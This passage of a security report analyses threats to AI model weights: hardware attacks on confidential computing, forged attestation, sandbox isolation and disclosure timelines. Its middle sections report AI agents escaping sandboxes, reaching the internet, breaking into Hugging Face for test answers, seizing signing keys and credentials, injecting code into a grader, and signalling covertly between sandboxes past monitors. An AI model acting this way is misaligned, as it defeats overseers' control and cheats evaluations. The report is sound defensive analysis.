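| Attack | Access needed | Chips | What the researchers obtained | Forged attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | AMD EPYC | Register contents, a disk-encryption key | Not shown |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a plugged-in device | AMD EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | Read and write access to protected memory | Yes, on the attacked server |
| TEE.fail | Host software and an interposer | Intel Xeon (5th generation), AMD Zen 5 | Intel's attestation key, other private keys | Yes for Intel, on any computer |
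| DDRop | Host software, BIOS and an interposer | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | Plaintext memory on Intel TDX | Yes for Intel, on the attacked server |

### Did the vendors ever promise protection from physical attacks?

Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail on the day it was disclosed. Intel confirmed in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6, and repeated that such attacks are out of scope. AMD stated in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation, for the same reason. NVIDIA's threat model also excludes such attacks. De Meulemeester and colleagues told Intel and AMD about DDRop before publishing it, but the companies' position on TEE.fail leaves little reason to expect a fix for chips already in use.

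This would be difficult to fix even if they wanted to. Intel has indicated that microcode cannot change the memory-encryption engine, so a fix requires new chips. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic for now. It notes that the consumer version of SGX resisted this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance.

The vendors can fairly argue that they disclosed the limits of their protection. Chuang and colleagues themselves cite papers from AMD in 2020 and Intel in 2021 that set out those limits, and they describe server products as designed for data centres whose operator provides the physical security. Protecting a chip against somebody who holds it is also much harder than protecting it against software. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, describes the vendors'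 assurance as covering a complete compromise of the operating system, which is different from physical access to the server.

The researchers reply that customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the cloud provider, which has physical access to the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that their attack needs such access only once, briefly, and that the rest is done in software. A dishonest technician could get that access, as could someone who tampers with the server during delivery or a government that compels the operator to grant it. Chuang and colleagues make a similar point about blockchain networks, some of which let anyone join from any location if their machine passes attestation.

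The researchers seem to have the stronger argument about model weights. It is odd to rely on protection against a hostile operator that holds only if the operator never physically tampers with the server. The protection still has some value in a large, well-guarded data centre, where an intruder is likely to be attacking remotely. It is much less useful when the party the lab is worried about owns the building, as when a model is delivered to a customer's own servers.

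### What a broken version still protects

According to the Mior paper, its attack gives an attacker nothing new against ordinary virtual machines, because those already trust their host and its firmware. So turning on confidential computing doesn't make the weights on a server easier to read, even if every attack in the table works on that server. Its benefit depends on how many attackers it still stops.

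Confidential computing should stop many attacks on weights in a server's memory. In November 2026, researchers who controlled a virtual machine on a DigitalOcean server used a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, to read 127 gigabytes of the server's memory. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that the flaw affects AMD hosts that let virtual machines run inside other virtual machines. An attacker who reads host memory this way should get only ciphertext from any confidential virtual machine on the host. So should an administrator who dumps the server's memory, or an intruder who controls the host's operating system but not its firmware.

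To get past that, the intruder needs either a flaw like Skyfall on a server that lacks the fix, or more access. Mior requires the server to start up with altered firmware, and the interposers require someone with a reason to be in the server room. These steps take time and leave evidence, such as an unplanned restart or an entry in a visitors' log. These obstacles would stop many criminals, but not an intelligence service that has recruited a technician.

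The risk also depends on how the deployment is designed. All four attacks target the CPU's side of the system. In the ordinary design, an attacker who can read the protected machine's memory gets the weights or their key. In the stricter design, only the GPU can obtain the key, so neither the key nor the weights would be in main memory, and nobody has demonstrated any of these attacks against this design. But the borrowed NVIDIA report shows that the developer must also check which GPU it is dealing with and which machine controls that GPU.

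### Why forged attestation is worse than a leak

An attacker who breaks memory encryption can read the data on one server, but has to control that server first. Forging attestation can get the lab to send the attacker the key that decrypts the weights. The key broker finds a valid signature and the expected measurement, so it encrypts the key for a machine the attacker controls and logs an ordinary release. With the key and a copy of the encrypted files, the attacker can decrypt the complete model.

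Forged attestation can also leave a developer worse off than if it had never used confidential computing. A cautious developer would otherwise keep its best model out of a data centre it did not trust, but a forged attestation may lead it to send the encrypted weights there.

With Mior and DDRop, the false report comes from a server the attacker has already taken over. The stolen Intel key is more dangerous because whoever holds it can sign false reports anywhere, and the key can be stolen from a server with no connection to the lab. Intel can revoke a key it knows is stolen, but the theft does not change the machine's status.

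Chuang and colleagues suggest a fairly simple partial defence, which is for users to accept reports only from specific processors that they know to be in secure locations, or to check that a machine is in a trusted cloud. Some blockchain projects have begun to do both. This should be easier for a lab, which knows which servers it has rented, than for a network that anyone may join. If the lab accepts reports only from those servers, a key stolen from an unrelated server is useless, and the attacker has to compromise one of the lab's. This doesn't protect the weights from the operator of those servers, whom confidential computing was supposed to exclude.

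The server's location also matters when every signature is genuine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual encryption for internet connections. An attacker can divert a connection so that the client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. This is possible because the protocol checks which software a server is running but not where the server is. Sardar's team tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The problem affects real services, including the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

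### The limits of the Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, told Pogorelec that the company's standard, which relies on attestation, "protects the model from the customer". This is the hardest use of attestation, because the customer may own the building, employ the technicians and have months alone with the hardware. Intel and AMD exclude that situation from their threat models.

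The evidence that the standard works is also thin so far. OPAQUE says it ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. But the public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 checks in the test suite pass, but they test the protocol's logic against synthetic certificates and don't cryptographically verify the GPU. To check that the hardware works as the protocol requires, a developer has to run a separate test on the machines it plans to use.

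No such test would reveal a stolen attestation key because, as Pogorelec notes, a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from an authorised key or one an attacker has extracted. Pogorelec adds that OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved this problem and refers readers to the research on physical attacks. The standard also lets a developer withdraw access if conditions change. This can stop the broker from releasing the decryption key again, but it cannot recover weights that a customer has already copied out of a compromised server.

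## Can hardware flaws undo the isolation of sandboxed AI agents?

In the attacks on confidential computing, the attacker already controls the server. An AI agent starts with far less control, but the lab lets it write and run code on the lab's own machines.

An agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a command line. The model runs on GPUs, but the commands it writes usually run on an ordinary CPU server, inside a sandbox meant to confine them. In the research sandboxes that OpenAI describes in its August 2026 technical report, agents had a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages.

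A processor applies the same page tables and permissions to a script that tidies a spreadsheet as to one that searches for passwords, regardless of who wrote them or why. At the hardware level, an agent is therefore in the same position as a malicious software package, because both are untrusted code running on the lab's own machines.

An agent can cause trouble without being malicious. According to The Stack, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj warned in a talk on 1 July 2026 that a model might try to gain root access in an "overzealous" attempt to help its user. An agent can also pick up hostile instructions from a web page or document it reads.

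### What each kind of sandbox leaves shared

In the talk, Bhardwaj compared the usual ways to confine an agent. The simplest is to run its commands as ordinary processes on the host, which is fast but gives them direct contact with the host's kernel. A container limits what the agent can see of the host and how much processor time and memory it can use. It can also block some system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, for example to open a file. The calls it allows still go to the host's kernel.

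gVisor, a tool developed at Google, filters more thoroughly. It intercepts many system calls before they reach the host's kernel, so an attacker may have to break gVisor first and the kernel afterwards. A microVM gives the agent a kernel of its own. An agent that gains root there controls only its own virtual machine, and to get any further it has to attack the hypervisor or the imitation disks and network cards. Bhardwaj preferred microVMs, though he did not claim that escape was impossible.

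These options differ much less in the hardware they share:

| Sandbox | Kernel that handles the agent's requests | Hardware shared with other sandboxes by default |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's | Processor cores, caches, main memory, storage |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor, then the host's | The same |
| MicroVM | Its own | The same, with a second layer of page tables |

A filter on system calls can block an attack that depends on a particular kernel service. But many side channels need only ordinary instructions, which run directly on the processor without passing through the filter. A microVM adds a boundary that the hardware enforces. Chipmakers' isolation of the branch predictor is supposed to apply across that boundary, but VMScape showed that it had gaps. None of the three kinds of sandbox gives an agent its own core, cache or memory chips unless the operator arranges that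 separately.

### Reading, taking over and communicating

A sandbox can fail in three ways, and they call for different defences.

CPU flaws such as Branch Target Reuse and VMScape can let an agent read data outside its sandbox without escaping, though too slowly to copy weights.

A sandboxed agent may take over the host. Its code then runs on the underlying machine with full rights, so it can open the other sandboxes there and use the machine's credentials and network connections. Software flaws are the usual route. Rowhammer is the main hardware route in the published research. GPUThor shows that Rowhammer can work even with error correction on, but that attack requires a sandbox with access to a vulnerable GPU.

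Two agents may also communicate when they are supposed to work separately. Because both cooperate, neither has to read anything it isn't allowed to, so access rules don't help. Agents can spoil a test by sharing answers. Such communication also weakens any safeguard in which one agent checks another's work. An agent without network access could also pass a secret to one that has it.

### How agents got out in 2026

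All three things happened at OpenAI in 2026, without any need for a hardware flaw.

The trouble began with an internal service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. Many sandboxes used the same login for it, and in May agents began leaving notes there for one another. One read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents did not need to exploit a vulnerability to leave these notes, because their login already allowed them to write to the service.

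In July, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym used a previously unknown flaw in the package service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, looking for solutions to the test. The test probably encouraged this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

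On 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and gain root access to the host machine. The same day, in a separate test, agents found a signing key that earlier attacks had left in a readable location. They used it to make themselves administrators, then obtained tokens for OpenAI's secrets-management service, its cloud identity service and the system that builds its software. Someone trying to steal model weights would want credentials like these.

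OpenAI then required microVMs for all work in this research environment and removed the package service from it. It also moved the weights of the models most involved to restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys. Bhardwaj had publicly recommended microVMs a week before the July agents reached the internet. MicroVMs would have made the kernel flaw harder to exploit, but they would not have closed the route through the package service, because OpenAI had deliberately connected that service to the sandboxes.

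Misconfiguration caused other escapes. OpenAI also describes tests at Irregular, an outside evaluator, in which a badly configured environment let its models reach the public internet, although their instructions stated that they had no access. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent stuck on a search task found a way past the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The company said the incident "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

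The agent used the connection harmlessly, asking for the capital of France and getting the answer "Paris", according to 虎嗅网's *Agent是关不住的* (2026). OpenAI's response was more worrying. Its monitoring raised an alarm within about 15 minutes and a reviewer confirmed it, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff ended it by hand some two and a half hours later. OpenAI paused all tool-based training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

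### The October report

OpenAI also had teams of its own agents attack copies of its research environment, and published the results on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The agents tried to contact an outside server, obtain internal resources beyond their boundary, and exchange information with agents in other sandboxes. OpenAI gave them source code, configuration details and information about possible weaknesses, so the tests measured what a very well-informed attacker could do.

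The agents found several ways out of microVMs. *Изолированные ИИ научились переговариваться через кеш CPU. OpenAI раскрыла опасный эксперимент* (Antipov, 2026) lists the affected software as Kata Containers (which runs containers inside small virtual machines), gVisor, Docker and the Linux kernel's security features. Many other companies use the same software. The agents also found hardware side channels between sandboxes that were not permitted to communicate. Most of these channels were slow, and researchers guided most of the tests.

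OpenAI responded with changes at several levels:

- It added monitoring for attempts to communicate through such channels.
- Frontier models no longer have access to the live internet during training, as Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports. They practise on a large stored copy of web pages instead.
- It tightened network restrictions and its emergency stop, and is helping to fix the open-source software in which its agents found flaws.
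- It reserved a large amount of computing power for further attacks of this kind. The results now form part of the case that OpenAI must make before it trains or tests a frontier model, according to 凤凰网's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026).

Monitoring leaves the shared hardware in place, so it works only if the monitor recognises an attempt to exploit it, and there is some reason to doubt that it will. 凤凰网 reports that the evaluator METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August and found gaps that could have let hundreds of an agent's recent actions go unchecked. OpenAI says it has fixed the gaps that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

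### Are software flaws so easy that hardware hardly matters?

The events of 2026 are a good argument for ignoring hardware flaws for now, because an agent that can escape through a shared login doesn't need to exploit the processor.

An experiment in Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) supports this more directly. An engineer there asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to escape from a virtual machine on a Linux computer with an AMD Zen 3 processor. The computer's protections against known CPU flaws were off. The agent detected this and tried to use such flaws to read the host's memory, but the results were too unreliable, and it escaped through software instead. On one attempt it used flaws whose fixes had not reached the computer's version of Linux. After the engineer installed newer software, the agent worked for about 12 hours and found a way out that combined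 three previously unknown flaws with one that Linux's developers had already fixed.

So even with the hardware's defences disabled, it was easier to escape through software. But this was one agent on one machine, and the task favoured software. The agent had to read a file on the host, which is simple for a program that has taken over the host but awkward for one that can only read small pieces of memory. Reading a short key already in memory would have been a fairer test of a hardware leak.

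The opposing view is that hardware will matter more as labs close the easier ways out of the sandbox. Trail of Bits also ran the agent against Firecracker, Amazon's microVM software, which has far fewer features to attack. The agent crashed the machine but did not escape, although the engineer thinks it might have with more time. 虎嗅网 reports that agents at OpenAI found markedly fewer new flaws and configuration errors as testing went on. A lab can completely remove a software flaw once it knows about it, but many CPU flaws remain in the chip even after spot mitigations.

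Agents are also well suited to slow attacks. L1TF Reloaded took about 14 hours to steal a key, not much longer than the agent at Trail of Bits spent on its last escape. That agent also looked up research papers on its own. A lab can counter slow attacks by shutting down each sandbox after a short time and starting the next one from a clean state, as Trail of Bits recommends, so that an attack that takes hours rarely has time to finish.

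The absence of hardware attacks from the incident reports is also weaker evidence than it seems, because such attacks are harder to notice. The July agents created accounts, crashed a service and set off alarms. A program that reads memory through a side channel does none of these things, and L1TF Reloaded went undetected on two commercial clouds.

Software deserves most of a lab's attention when the worry is that an agent will take over the host, because OpenAI's agents were still finding software escapes from microVMs in October. But hardware already matters for communication between sandboxes, because two agents on the same chip share it even if their microVMs have no bugs. How much an agent could gain by reading memory depends mostly on what the lab keeps on the machine.

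### What to keep off an agent's machine

The safest assumption is that an agent can eventually read anything in the memory of the machine it runs on. Some secrets should therefore never be there:

- The keys that decrypt model weights, and any credential that gives access to the storage where the weights are kept.
- Keys that sign things, such as login tokens or software updates. In July, a single signing key let agents make themselves administrators again after OpenAI had begun to shut them out.
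- Credentials for the systems that build software, manage identities or monitor the agents.
- The answers to the agent's test and the program that grades it. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to inject code into the grader's container.

The weights belong on this list too. An agent that does machine-learning research may need a GPU, which should be in a server that doesn't hold frontier weights or load them through its main memory.

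A machine has to hold at least one secret, because it needs a credential to collect its work and send back its logs. The lab can make that credential valid for one task and a short time, but it also has to limit what the credential can reach. In some of OpenAI's October tests, the agents began with control of the host and looked for a way to the internet through internal services that were allowed limited outside connections. Antipov reports that they found vulnerabilities in almost every service they examined.

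### What separate processor cores achieve

The lab can also reduce what sandboxes share by reserving whole cores for each one for as long as it runs. Many server processors can run two programs on a core at the same time, and the two share the core's innermost cache and much of its prediction hardware. If sandboxes don't share cores, flaws that expose only data on the attacker's own core, such as L1TF and AMD's Transient Scheduler Attacks, reveal much less about other sandboxes.

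Sandboxes on separate cores may still share hardware outside those cores, including the L3 cache, memory and storage devices, so some covert channels remain. Core separation also doesn't protect against Rowhammer.

Core separation also can't keep the host's own software off the agent's core. When a virtual machine needs something from the hypervisor, the hypervisor typically runs on the same core, which puts its data there too. L1TF Reloaded used this to get around core separation on Google's cloud, but Amazon's hypervisor had no other customer's data to expose. Separate cores therefore work best when the host software has no access to secrets.

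The main drawback of reserving a core for each sandbox is that the core would sit idle much of the time, because a sandbox often has nothing to do while the model works out its next command. A lab with thousands of agents will therefore be tempted to share cores, as AWS does on its "burstable" machines.

A cheaper arrangement is to group agents by which ones are allowed to communicate. Agents working together on a task can share a machine, because they are allowed to exchange information anyway. Agents that must stay independent, such as an agent and the one that checks its work, should run on different machines.

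## How long do hardware flaws stay hidden, and how long do fixes take?

A lab can arrange its machines around a hardware flaw it knows about, for example by giving each sandbox its own processor cores, but it can't plan in the same way for a flaw that nobody has published. The dates of past discoveries give a rough idea of how long chips stay in use with such flaws.

The hidden period runs from the first sale of an affected product until someone reports the flaw to the manufacturer. The repair period runs from that report until the manufacturer offers a fix for every product it intends to repair. Real repairs take longer than the figures below because customers still have to install the fix, and vendors rarely publish how many have done so.

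### Eight flaws and their dates

The table includes two flaws that this report has not yet described. Downfall, which a Google researcher made public in 2023, lets a program read data that other programs have left in an Intel core's internal registers. The Zen divider flaw leaks data through the circuit that divides fractional numbers in AMD's first Zen processors, though AMD expects it to leak little in practice.

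For some flaws, the date of the private report isn't public. In those rows, the hidden period ends at publication or the first fix, whichever came first, so it is an upper limit. The repair period starts at the same point, so it is a lower limit.

| Flaw | First affected product | Private report | Publication | First fix | Fix in general use | Hidden | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre | Nov 1995 | Jun 2017 | Jan 2018 | Jan 2018 | Mar 2018 | 21.6 years | 9 months |
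| Downfall | Aug 2015 | Aug 2022 | Aug 2023 | Aug 2023 | Aug 2023 | 7 years | 12 months |
| Zen divider flaw | Jun 2017 | About Jul 2025 | Apr 2026 | Apr 2026 | Unknown | 8 years | At least 9 months |
| Transient Scheduler Attacks | Nov 2020 | Not public | Jul 2025 | Jul 2025 | Incomplete in Nov 2026 | Up to 4.7 years | Over 16 months |
| GPUBreach | Dec 2020 | Nov 2025 | Apr 2026 | Partial (ECC) | None | 4.9 years | Open |
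| GPUThor | Dec 2020 | Not public | Aug 2026 | Partial (settings) | None | Up to 5.7 years | Open |
| Skyfall | Mar 2021 at the earliest | Before Aug 2026 | Nov 2026 | Aug 2026 | Planned from Nov 2026 | Up to 5.4 years | At least 3 months |
| LeftoverLocals (AMD) | Mar 2022 or earlier | Sep 2023 | Jan 2024 | May 2024 | Oct 2025 or later | At least 1.5 years | At least 25 months |

Some of these dates are less certain than they look. The 1995 date for Spectre is when Intel released the Pentium Pro, an early processor with speculative execution, but the researchers tested much newer chips. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-54505* (2026) shows that AMD reserved the divider flaw's number in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, on 23 July 2025. Companies can reserve numbers in batches, so AMD may have learned of the flaw somewhat earlier or later. The start date for Skyfall is when AMD first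 sold server chips with SEV-SNP, the protection that Skyfall breaks.

The median flaw on the list stayed hidden for about five and a half years. Cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years, so a flaw in a server that a lab buys today could easily stay hidden until the server is about to be replaced.

Repair times depend mostly on whether software or microcode can stop the attack. They could stop Downfall, and Intel released its fix on the day of publication, 349 days after the private report. Intel had to withdraw some of its first microcode fixes for Spectre in January 2018 because they made computers restart unexpectedly. It finished releasing fixes for products from the previous five years that March. More than eight years later, on 29 September 2026, Kovacs reported Branch Target Reuse, a variant of Spectre v2.

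Fixes can also fail after years of use. AMD's saferet defence dates from August 2023, and Trujillo and Yan's method for bypassing it became public three years later. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the problem to how Linux implements the defence. It lists every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 4 as needing attention, although the researchers demonstrated the behaviour only on the first two.

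Fixing a flaw in the silicon itself has to wait for a new chip. 快科技's *AMD Zen 6传来好消息！彻底不受VMScape漏洞影响* (2026) reports that AMD's next processors, Zen 6, will be immune to VMScape because they isolate the branch predictor's stored targets more strongly. All five earlier generations since 2017 rely on software to prevent the attack.

### How AMD corrected its statement about Zen 5

The Transient Scheduler Attacks have the most complicated repair history in the table because AMD first said one generation of chips was unaffected, and those chips turned out to leak data.

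AMD disclosed two of these flaws, TSA-SQ and TSA-L1, on 8 July 2025. Google told customers on three older generations of AMD server chips to update their operating systems and then stop and restart their virtual machines. AMD said its newest generation, Zen 5, was not vulnerable to either flaw.

Sixteen months later, The Hacker News reported that AMD had changed its position. AMD now described Zen 5 as "impacted differently from previously characterized AMD processors". The Xen Project, which maintains a widely used hypervisor, pointed out that AMD had previously called these chips safe. AMD also disclosed a third flaw, which Xen calls TSA-Fill, that can expose data in a core's innermost cache. Microcode updates for all three flaws on Zen 5 had been in Linux's public firmware collection since 23 September 2026, about seven weeks before the announcement.

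Google had already protected virtual machines from one another, but customers still had to protect the programs inside each one:

1. Install the fix from the operating system's maker, once there is one.
2. Wait for Google to update the description of the processor that it gives the virtual machine. A patched operating system needs this description to switch on its protection.
3. Stop the virtual machine and start it again. A reboot presumably leaves the old description in place.

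Google didn't say how customers could tell that the second step had happened, and it offered no interim measure for operating systems without a fix. On 12 November, Debian, a popular version of Linux, had fixed TSA-Fill only in its development branch, so its users were among those left without one. Customers who rented whole physical servers had to apply the fixes to their own operating systems or hypervisors, while users of Cloud Run, where Google manages the machines, didn't need to do anything.

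The affected machines included Google's G4 series, which comes with NVIDIA GPUs. An AI developer who rented one in 2025 and checked AMD's list would have concluded that they didn't need to do anything. "Not affected" means that the vendor found no leak in its tests, and AMD's wording suggests that Zen 5 leaks in a way the earlier tests did not cover.

### Who knows during an embargo

Most of the researchers in the table followed coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately, the vendor prepares a fix, and the two agree on a date to publish. Until then, everyone who knows about the flaw is under an embargo, which is a promise to keep it secret.

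More people usually learn of a flaw before the public does, because the chipmaker may need help from server makers, the developers of operating systems and hypervisors, and the largest clouds. The GPUBreach team told NVIDIA on 11 November 2025 and Google, AWS and Microsoft later, according to CyberInsider. The public learned of the attack in April 2026, after an embargo of about five months.

Smaller companies and governments often aren't told about a flaw before it becomes public. Intel learned of Spectre and Meltdown in June 2017 and told some large customers, but it did not inform US government cybersecurity officials before the news leaked the following January. Most AI labs probably aren't told early either. A lab that rents from a large cloud provider still benefits from the embargo, because the provider can protect its hosts early, as Google did on Zen 5. A lab with its own servers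 can only start protecting them on the day of publication.

The best argument for a long embargo is that a hardware fix goes through several companies before operators can install it. AMD's microcode for Skyfall is dated 12 August 2026, but AMD planned to give server makers the complete firmware only in November, and the server makers then have to test it and send it to their customers (The Hacker News). If researchers had published in August, attackers could have read how the flaw works months before most operators could install the full fix. Even getting responses from vendors takes time. In a case involving a firmware tool from the motherboard maker GIGABYTE, CERT/CC notified vendors on 17 March 2026. GIGABYTE's statement is dated 11 May and AMD's is dated 4 June.

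The argument for a short embargo is that others may already know about the flaw. Several teams found Spectre and Meltdown independently within months of one another, after the flaws had gone unnoticed for two decades. Anyone who finds a flaw and doesn't report it can use it throughout the embargo, while potential victims don't know to take precautions.

AI strengthens this argument. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's standard embargo from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic's reasons are that models can now help write fixes and that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Once a patch is available, the company will wait 30 days instead of 45 before sharing full technical details. If attackers are already using a flaw,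 it will still publish after seven days.

Every repair period in the table is longer than 30 days. Anthropic makes an exception for flaws in software that is hard to deploy and flaws that require a change to a technical specification, and most hardware flaws would presumably qualify too. If the exception covers nearly every hardware flaw, the new policy won't do much to speed up hardware disclosure.

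GPUThor's researchers compromised by publishing their paper before their code. NVIDIA published its notice on 21 August 2026, the paper followed on 25 August, and the researchers scheduled the code's release for 15 November, according to The Next Web. That gave operators 86 days from the notice to change their settings before attackers could copy a working program. This seems sensible for a flaw with no complete fix, since waiting longer would not have produced one and operators could use the advice immediately.

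### What a list of discovered flaws leaves out

The table can't give the average lifetime of a hardware flaw, because it contains only flaws that somebody found and reported. Suppose a chip from 2020 has four flaws, which researchers would need 2, 5, 10 and 20 years to find. A list made in 2026 would contain the first two:

average on the list: (2 + 5) ÷ 2 = 3.5 years

true average: (2 + 5 + 10 + 20) ÷ 4 = 9.25 years

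The bias is worst for new chips. Zen 5 went on sale in 2024, so no flaw in it can yet have stayed hidden for much longer than two years. The shorter periods in the lower half of the table are therefore poor evidence that researchers have been finding flaws faster since Spectre.

There is also an opposite bias, toward overestimating how long new flaws will stay hidden. Few people looked for leaks from speculative execution before 2018, so much of Spectre's 21.6 years passed without a serious search. Now that hundreds of researchers know what to look for, a similar flaw in a new chip might not stay hidden nearly as long. The eight flaws are well-documented cases, not a random sample.

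The dates also don't show who else knew about a flaw, because the hidden period ends when somebody tells the manufacturer. The table would look the same whether or not an intelligence service found Downfall in 2017 and kept quiet.

The number of discoveries is still rising, though it should eventually fall if researchers are running out of flaws to find. Arteris' *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* counts the entries in the US vulnerability database that carry a hardware label: 1 in 2010, 2 in 2015, 115 in 2020, 265 in 2022 and 566 in 2025. Much of the jump before 2020 probably reflects labelling, since the classification scheme only gained a proper set of hardware categories in 2020. But the count also grew by about 37% a year from 2020 to 2025.

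Raw vulnerability counts can mislead. In November 2026, Intel and AMD published more than 50 advisories covering over 200 vulnerabilities, some without an available fix (Kovacs, 2026, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*). Many of these vulnerabilities were in graphics drivers and other software, not in silicon. The counts also omit some flaws. In the GIGABYTE case, AMD declined to assign a CVE number because it no longer supported the affected products.

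Researchers also keep finding flaws in old designs. Besides the divider flaw, a flaw in Zen 2 processors became public in 2026, about seven years after those chips went on sale. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-54518*, the flaw could let an attacker corrupt instructions that run with higher privileges.

This evidence makes it very likely that the chips now in AI data centres contain serious unpublished flaws. It does not show how many of those flaws would help a thief obtain weights, or whether anyone has found them.

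### Has anyone used these flaws in a real attack?

No public report shows attackers using any of the eight flaws to steal data from a real victim. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and in November 2026 it listed none of the three Transient Scheduler Attacks. The closest case to a real attack is probably from 2021, when a security researcher found working Spectre exploits on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files. The exploits apparently came from a commercial toolkit for testing companies' defences, and their discovery is not evidence of a theft.

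The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none have happened, because side-channel attacks leave few traces. The L1TF Reloaded experiments, for example, went undetected. If a company noticed that someone had used a stolen key, its investigators would probably suspect phishing or a careless employee before suspecting the processor.

Bayes' rule shows how much the silence should count. Let *p* be the probability that attackers are using a flaw, before considering the lack of reports, and let *m* be the chance that such attacks would go unreported. After hearing of no attacks, the probability becomes

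*pm* ÷ (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

If *p* starts at 10% and attacks would go unreported 95% of the time, the lack of reported cases lowers the probability only to 9.5%. If attacks would go unreported 20% of the time, it falls to 2.2%. These inputs are illustrative, but the first case resembles a quiet CPU leak. GPU Rowhammer causes memory errors and can crash a card, so it should be easier to notice, which makes the lack of reported cases more informative.

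Another, simpler explanation for the silence is that most attackers, like OpenAI's agents, can get what they want without hardware flaws. This is convincing for ordinary criminals, but less convincing for an intelligence service attacking a well-defended lab. Such a service would also be careful not to get caught.

### Is AI shortening the hidden period?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* described how an internal research model found a flaw in EDK II, the open-source code on which most server makers base their firmware. Google had found the same flaw with its own AI.

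The faulty code dates from April 2008. It handles network booting, in which a computer loads its operating system from another machine, as companies often do when they set up many servers at once. An attacker who can reach a server while it boots this way can crash it. If they also know the server's firmware version, they may be able to run code before the operating system loads. Google's researchers used this to start an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot on, which Secure Boot is meant to prevent.

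*Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini-based system found the flaw in May and Anthropic's model found it in early September. Google's system cross-checks possible flaws, discards duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the code, all before an engineer looks at the result. Anthropic's model worked from the code alone, without crash reports or testing tools. It also wrote a fix, which Anthropic's researchers checked before sending it to the maintainers.

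Nobody reported the flaw for 18 years, and then two AI systems found it within about four months of each other. Researchers who disclosed nine other bugs in the same package in January 2024 had missed this one. But the code was an easy target, because the package had been without a designated maintainer since mid-2023.

AI did much less to shorten the repair. The EDK II maintainers merged the fix on 15 October and published their advisory a week later. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reports that the server maker HPE had fixed firmware ready by mid-November, while Supermicro offered it for many older boards only on request. Anthropic estimates that critical fixes of this kind take 6 to 12 months or more to reach machines in use. Exploit code for the flaw is reportedly already public. The maintainers now argue that keeping such discoveries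 secret achieves little if someone else's AI can repeat them cheaply.

Firmware is software, however, so a model can read its source code and a vendor can replace it. Chip designs are mostly trade secrets, and finding a flaw usually takes many experiments on the finished processor. Arteris, which sells tools for checking the security of chip designs, adds that AI models have far fewer hardware designs than software projects to learn from. It compares 395 million public software repositories on GitHub with fewer than 900 designs in OpenCores, a large archive of open hardware.

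Writing after Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Arteris knew of no flaw like Spectre or Meltdown that AI had found. There still seems to be no published case of an AI discovering a new flaw of this kind in a commercial processor. The nearest result is the set of side channels between sandboxes in OpenAI's October report. These were probably a new use of a known weakness, since programs that share a cache have long been able to communicate through it.

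This may not last. Arteris also reported that the leading models had found nothing in firmware like EDK II, but by December Google and Anthropic had each published a counterexample. Automated testing already finds processor flaws without AI. In 2023 a Google researcher found Zenbleed, a serious data leak in Zen 2 chips, by running large numbers of randomly generated programs and looking for wrong results. An AI agent can write such tests, run them around the clock and read the published papers on earlier flaws.

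Chipmakers have an advantage in this search because they have access to their own designs. Intel's *Securing Hardware and Software for the AI Era with Project Glasswing* says that the company will use Claude Mythos Preview to examine drivers and firmware, and will do exploratory work on some hardware. If that succeeds, Intel could find flaws before a chip goes on sale, when it can still correct the design. Faster discovery also carries risks for chips already in data centres, because attackers can search too and a repair may have to wait for the next generation.

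## What protects weights against hardware flaws that nobody has found?

A lab can't patch a flaw that nobody has reported, but it can set up its systems so that an attacker who exploits one finds little worth stealing or can't extract it quickly. These measures work no matter which chip has the flaw, but none of them protects the weights completely.

### Machines that run one trust group's code

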